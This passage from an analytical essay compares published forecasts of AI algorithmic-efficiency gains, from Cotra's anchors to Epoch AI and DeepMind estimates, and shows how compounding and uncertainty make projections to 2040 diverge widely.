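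*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 blog post, extended the 16-month trend at its full rate and got an efficiency gain of about 160× by 2030. The author widened this to a range of 100× to 1,000×, partly because a new architecture can bring a sudden jump. A commenter objected that researchers had spent years tuning their methods on the same few datasets, so the gains would not carry over to unsolved problems. The author agreed to put less weight on algorithms and later added a note saying so.

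### How the early forecasts compare with later measurements

Astral Codex Ten describes John Crox's 2025 review of the assumptions behind Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's original. Both forecasts had effective compute growing about 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 10.7×. They had algorithmic efficiency growing 1.3× a year, compared with 3.0× in Epoch's data. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic rate accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute growth.

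An error of this size moves the date by many years. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and the median of Cotra's anchors was about 10³⁴ FLOP. Closing that gap of eleven orders of magnitude takes about 20 years at 3.6× a year but 11 years at 10.7×. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of target. Matching AlexNet is easy, and progress looks faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. This can only be part of the explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu found fast progress even for a target close to AlexNet's accuracy.

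A larger problem is that the 3.0× includes gains from better training data, which the ImageNet trend Cotra started from excluded. In Patel and Han's small models, better training methods alone gained 1.24× a year, within Cotra's range. Including better text raised the gain to 1.57× a year, above that range.

So Cotra may have been roughly right about algorithms in the narrow sense, at least for small models. But her model depended on the total fall in the compute required for a given capability, whatever the cause, and every estimate that includes data puts that fall at faster than 1.3×. Nobody can yet check her argument that the compute required falls more slowly for a transformative model than for a benchmark.

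The projection of 160× by 2030 has the same mixed result. At 3× a year, efficiency would have improved 160-fold in 4.6 years, so the projection was far too slow. At 1.57× a year, it would take 11 years, so the projection was slightly too fast. Training methods alone, at 1.24× a year, would yield less than a ninefold gain over the decade.

### A ceiling on the gains

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that includes a limit on algorithmic progress. The forecast uses the Direct Approach, which estimates from the Chinchilla formula how much compute a model would need before readers had trouble telling its scientific writing from an expert's. In the forecast's simulation, transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes that amount.

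The rate of algorithmic progress starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's result for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. That is 10^0.4, or 2.5×. Epoch AI multiplied it by a factor for the difference between vision and transformative AI, and then applied the ceiling:

efficiency gain = L × (1 − e^(−G/L))

G = 10^(r × (year − 2022))

Here r is the adjusted rate in orders of magnitude per year, G is the gain if there were no limit, and L is the largest possible gain. If G is a tenth of L, the formula lowers G by only 5 percent. If G is many times L, the result is L. Progress therefore continues at nearly full speed until the gain is within a factor of ten of L.

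Epoch AI took both the adjustment and the ceiling from a poll of its own researchers. The median adjustment is 0.66, which lowers the rate from 2.5× to about 1.8× a year. The median ceiling is a gain of about 160,000×, but the 80 percent interval runs from about 180× to a trillion, which is too wide to show where the ceiling is. With the median values, projected efficiency in 2040 is 50,000 times that of 2022, or 60,000 times without a ceiling.

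The appendix with the simulation's settings gives a starting rate of 0.55 instead of 0.4. Its 80 percent interval, 0.35 to 0.75, is the same as in an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI says it replaced in July 2023, so the appendix is probably out of date. The difference in rates is small, but the ceiling matters only at the higher one, where the median ceiling reduces the gain by 2040 from 3.7 million× to 160,000×.

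The forecast's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2084. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

### Efficiency that follows compute

A forecaster can make efficiency gains depend on the growth of compute instead of setting a ceiling on efficiency. Compute cannot keep growing at its present pace, so the forecast gains slow down even if the forecaster doesn't assume where they end.

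In 2022 Epoch AI projected how growth in training compute might slow. Training compute had doubled every six months since about 2010, compared with roughly every 20 months as was typical in earlier decades. The projection assumes a gradual return to something like the older pace, with a 75 percent weight on the fast trend lasting about 8 more years, 20 percent on 12 years and 5 percent on 18 years.

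The median projection for the largest run of 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP. That was close but a little low, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs had probably exceeded 10^26 by then. For 2040 the median is 10^32.4 FLOP, with a range of 10^29.3 to 10^34.7. This range covers more than five orders of magnitude, even though the projection includes an explicit slowdown and excludes algorithmic progress.

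Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed the years to 2040 on the organization's podcast in 2025. In the scenario they consider most likely, algorithms improve mainly because researchers can run many experiments, including large ones. If growth in compute slows to a tenth of its current speed, they expect algorithmic progress to slow to a tenth as well. If they are wrong about this, they say, algorithms would become by far the most important source of progress.

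Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. In their formal model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. It rules out any acceleration from software alone.

Edelman also has a rule of thumb, which she calls very approximate, for the growth of AI infrastructure. The next tenfold increase takes one year, the one after it two years, then three, and so on. Five tenfold increases would then take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 years, so compute would grow 100,000-fold from 2025 to 2040. At a constant 5× a year it would grow 30 billion-fold. Suppose that efficiency now triples while compute grows fivefold, and that the two slow down in proportion. The efficiency gain over those fifteen years would be

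100,000^(ln 3 / ln 5) ≈ 2,600×

compared with 14 million× at a constant 3× a year. The two speakers did not make this calculation, but it shows how much their assumption about compute would change an ordinary extrapolation.

They expect AI to do all the cognitive work that people do by about 2035, though Sevilla's median estimate is as much as a decade later than his most likely date. They say their models break down around 2040, after robots have also started doing work, and they don't estimate how fast algorithms will be getting more efficient by then.

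Edelman's rule is partly a reaction to GATE, an earlier Epoch AI model that simulates investment in AI and its effect on economic growth. GATE's investors weigh the probability of future returns and may commit very large sums early. Edelman thinks real investors will spend a multiple of AI's current revenue, perhaps ten times. If she is right, compute would grow more slowly than it does in GATE, and any efficiency gains that depend on compute would also come later.

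Gundlach and colleagues criticise forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at every level of compute. They cite 2025 work by Erdil and colleagues, who built GATE, and by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI system would need to reach that point. It updates the forecast regularly, and its mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier.

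A forecast built this way is less sensitive to the efficiency rate than it seems. If efficiency turns out to have been growing 10× a year instead of 3×, effective compute has grown faster than thought, but each doubling of the time horizon must also have taken more of it. As long as compute and efficiency keep growing at their old rates, the two corrections cancel and the predicted date stays the same. Once chips become harder to get, the date depends on how much of the past progress came from efficiency and whether efficiency can keep improving without the same growth in compute.

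### Scenarios instead of rates

*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes three near-term futures without using yearly rates. If developers cannot get enough additional data, small and specialised systems dominate the market. If they can generate more data but algorithms gain little from it, work on large models continues, but small systems probably still dominate. If data are plentiful and new algorithms also use them more efficiently, ever-larger models remain important.

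Unlike a yearly rate, these scenarios specify which advances are necessary. They also depend on observable developments, such as whether training on synthetic data improves large models and whether anyone finds a more efficient replacement for the transformer. But they don't estimate the size of the gains, and they were not meant to extend to 2040.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and all four are considered plausible. Each has a historical parallel. For example, passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially for two decades because new methods replaced old ones. According to the report, exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic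 techniques is technically feasible until around 2030, but experts disagree about how long the efficiency gains can last beyond that.

Even for 2030, the report gives two different figures for the growth of training compute. Its summary says compute could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits, while a later passage says the current trend would bring a roughly 3,000-fold increase. These figures correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth, so the two extra years multiply the result by 25.

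### Fourteen years at a constant rate

If efficiency improves by the same factor f every year, the total gain over the fourteen years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040 is f^14. The table applies this to five published rates. It also shows the training compute needed in 2040 to match a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now. The last figure is how long that training would take on a single chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the speed an Nvidia H100 reaches in practice.

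| Yearly factor | Origin of the rate | Gain by the end of 2040 | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Training methods alone, small models | 20× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1,950 years |
| 1.57× | Training methods and text, small models | 550× | 9 × 10²³ | 72 years |
| 2.1× | Ablation experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 32,000× | 1.5 × 10²² | 15 months |
| 3× | Catalogues of language models | 4.8 million× | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
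| 10× | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 100 trillion× | 5 × 10¹² | 0.01 seconds |

The run would take almost 40,000 years on one such chip today. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, one chip could repeat it in about three days in 2040. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 930 million parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2 had in 2019. The 3× rate implies that this model would match one of today's leading systems, which is hard to believe, although no theorem rules it out.

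At 10× a year, training a leading AI system from scratch would eventually take only 5 × 10¹² FLOP, about what an existing model with 70 billion parameters uses to write 36 tokens, or a sentence or two. If trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the new system would have about 200,000 parameters. This result is absurd, so Ho's estimate cannot hold for fourteen more years, though it may still be right for the past few.

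Even the slower rates are extrapolations, and a reasonable-looking result doesn't make them reliable. But a forecast that uses a rate of 3× or more needs either a slowdown or an explanation of how a model with so few parameters could do everything today's largest models can.

The difference matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, points out that rules tied to training compute stop working once people can train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. In its extreme case, a single consumer chip is enough. In the table, a constant gain of 3× a year brings the training of a model at today's frontier close to that case by 2040. At 1.57× a year, the same run would still take a month on more than 800 chips.

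In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, extrapolate the growth of effective compute over ten years. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, which gives 11.25×, and round this down to 10×. At that rate, effective compute grows 10 billion-fold in a decade. Without the rounding, the result would be more than three times as large.

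They support the 3× figure partly with the ImageNet studies, though Hernandez and Brown found only 1.68× and Erdil and Besiroglu about 2.5×. They also consider what would happen if investment stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving. The cost of a fixed task would then fall by at least 4× each year, so work that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

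They argue that today's AI abilities will become cheap and widely available even if the estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years. If costs fell a thousandfold in ten years instead of a millionfold, the billion-dollar task would still cost only $1 million. A forecast of what the most advanced systems will be able to do is less robust, because it depends on abilities that are not yet available at any price.

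### Adding a slowdown

Suppose that efficiency gains start at 3× a year and that the logarithm of the yearly factor halves every five years. The factor is then √3, or 1.73×, after five years and 1.32× after ten. If h is the number of years in which the logarithm halves, the total gain after T years is

ln(gain) = ln 3 × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

With h = 5 and T = 14, this comes to 1.10 × 7.21 × 0.856 = 6.79, for a gain of e^6.79, or about 890×. At a constant 3× a year, the same gain would take just over six years. To match a training run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, a developer in 2040 would need about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used to train Gopher. That much computation would take 45 years on one chip or 16 days on a thousand.

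| Time in which the logarithm halves | Gain by 2040, starting at 3× | Gain by 2040, starting at 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 890× | 1.5 million× |
| 10 years | 19,000× | 910 million× |
| 20 years | 200,000× | 120 billion× |
| Never | 4.8 million× | 100 trillion× |

No measurement supports a halving time of five years over ten or twenty, yet the choice among them can change the result by a factor of more than 200 when the starting rate is 3×. With a five-year halving time, the total gain can never exceed about 2,800×. Any slowdown of this form implies a ceiling, so a forecaster who assumes one should say whether they believe that ceiling exists.

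A forecast that starts at 10× a year and slows quickly gives a total gain by 2040 within about a factor of three of one that stays at 3× a year. Two forecasters can therefore roughly agree about 2040 while disagreeing about both the current rate and how it will change. Their forecasts for the end of 2030 would differ more, by about 15-fold, so progress by then could show which forecast was closer.

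### How an uncertain rate compounds

If the yearly factor is off by 20 percent, the gain after fourteen years is off by a factor of 1.2^14, or about 13. Published estimates of the yearly factor differ by much more than 20 percent. *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3× to 60×. At 60× a year, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 64 FLOP in 2040, which is implausibly few.

The errors accumulate like this because the studies disagree about the average rate of progress, and an error in that rate repeats every year. Over 14 years, a yearly uncertainty of 1.5-fold becomes 290-fold. If progress instead varied at random from one year to the next, good years would partly make up for bad ones, and the uncertainty in the logarithm of the total would be only √14, or about 3.7, times that of a single year. The same 1.5-fold uncertainty would then become 4.6-fold.

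Averages can also mislead. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2× or 4.5× a year, the gain after fourteen years is either 16,000× or 1.4 billion×. The mean, about 700 million×, comes almost entirely from the faster rate and describes neither outcome well. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty margins "rapidly explode" under exponential growth, so a mean or median may be of little use for decisions.

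Cotra's report gave too little weight to this uncertainty. According to Astral Codex Ten, her analysis gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised her for using fixed values for the fall in chip prices and the gain in efficiency, which he thought should be probability distributions that change over time.

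The length of the past record also limits forecasts. An error in the slope of a fitted straight line has a larger effect further from the middle of the data. A fourteen-year series ends seven years from its middle, and a forecast fourteen years after that is 21 years from the middle. The error due to the slope is therefore three times as large on a logarithmic scale, so a 2-fold uncertainty at the end of the series becomes 8-fold in the forecast.

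That is the favourable case, because it assumes that the same straight line describes both periods. Testing this once would require fitting a line to fourteen years of data and comparing it with the next fourteen. The available records are too short for that, because AlexNet appeared in 2012, the catalogue behind the 3× estimate covers eleven years, and the price data begin in 2023.

Shorter tests are possible, but their results are discouraging. Hernandez and Brown's method would have given a halving time of about 28 months in March 2017 and 14 months in July 2017. Over fourteen years, the first implies a gain of 64× and the second 4,096×, although only four months and two new networks separate them. A series like this can support a rough estimate for the next few years, but an estimate for 2040 depends on compute, research effort and data quality growing as they did while the series was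 recorded.
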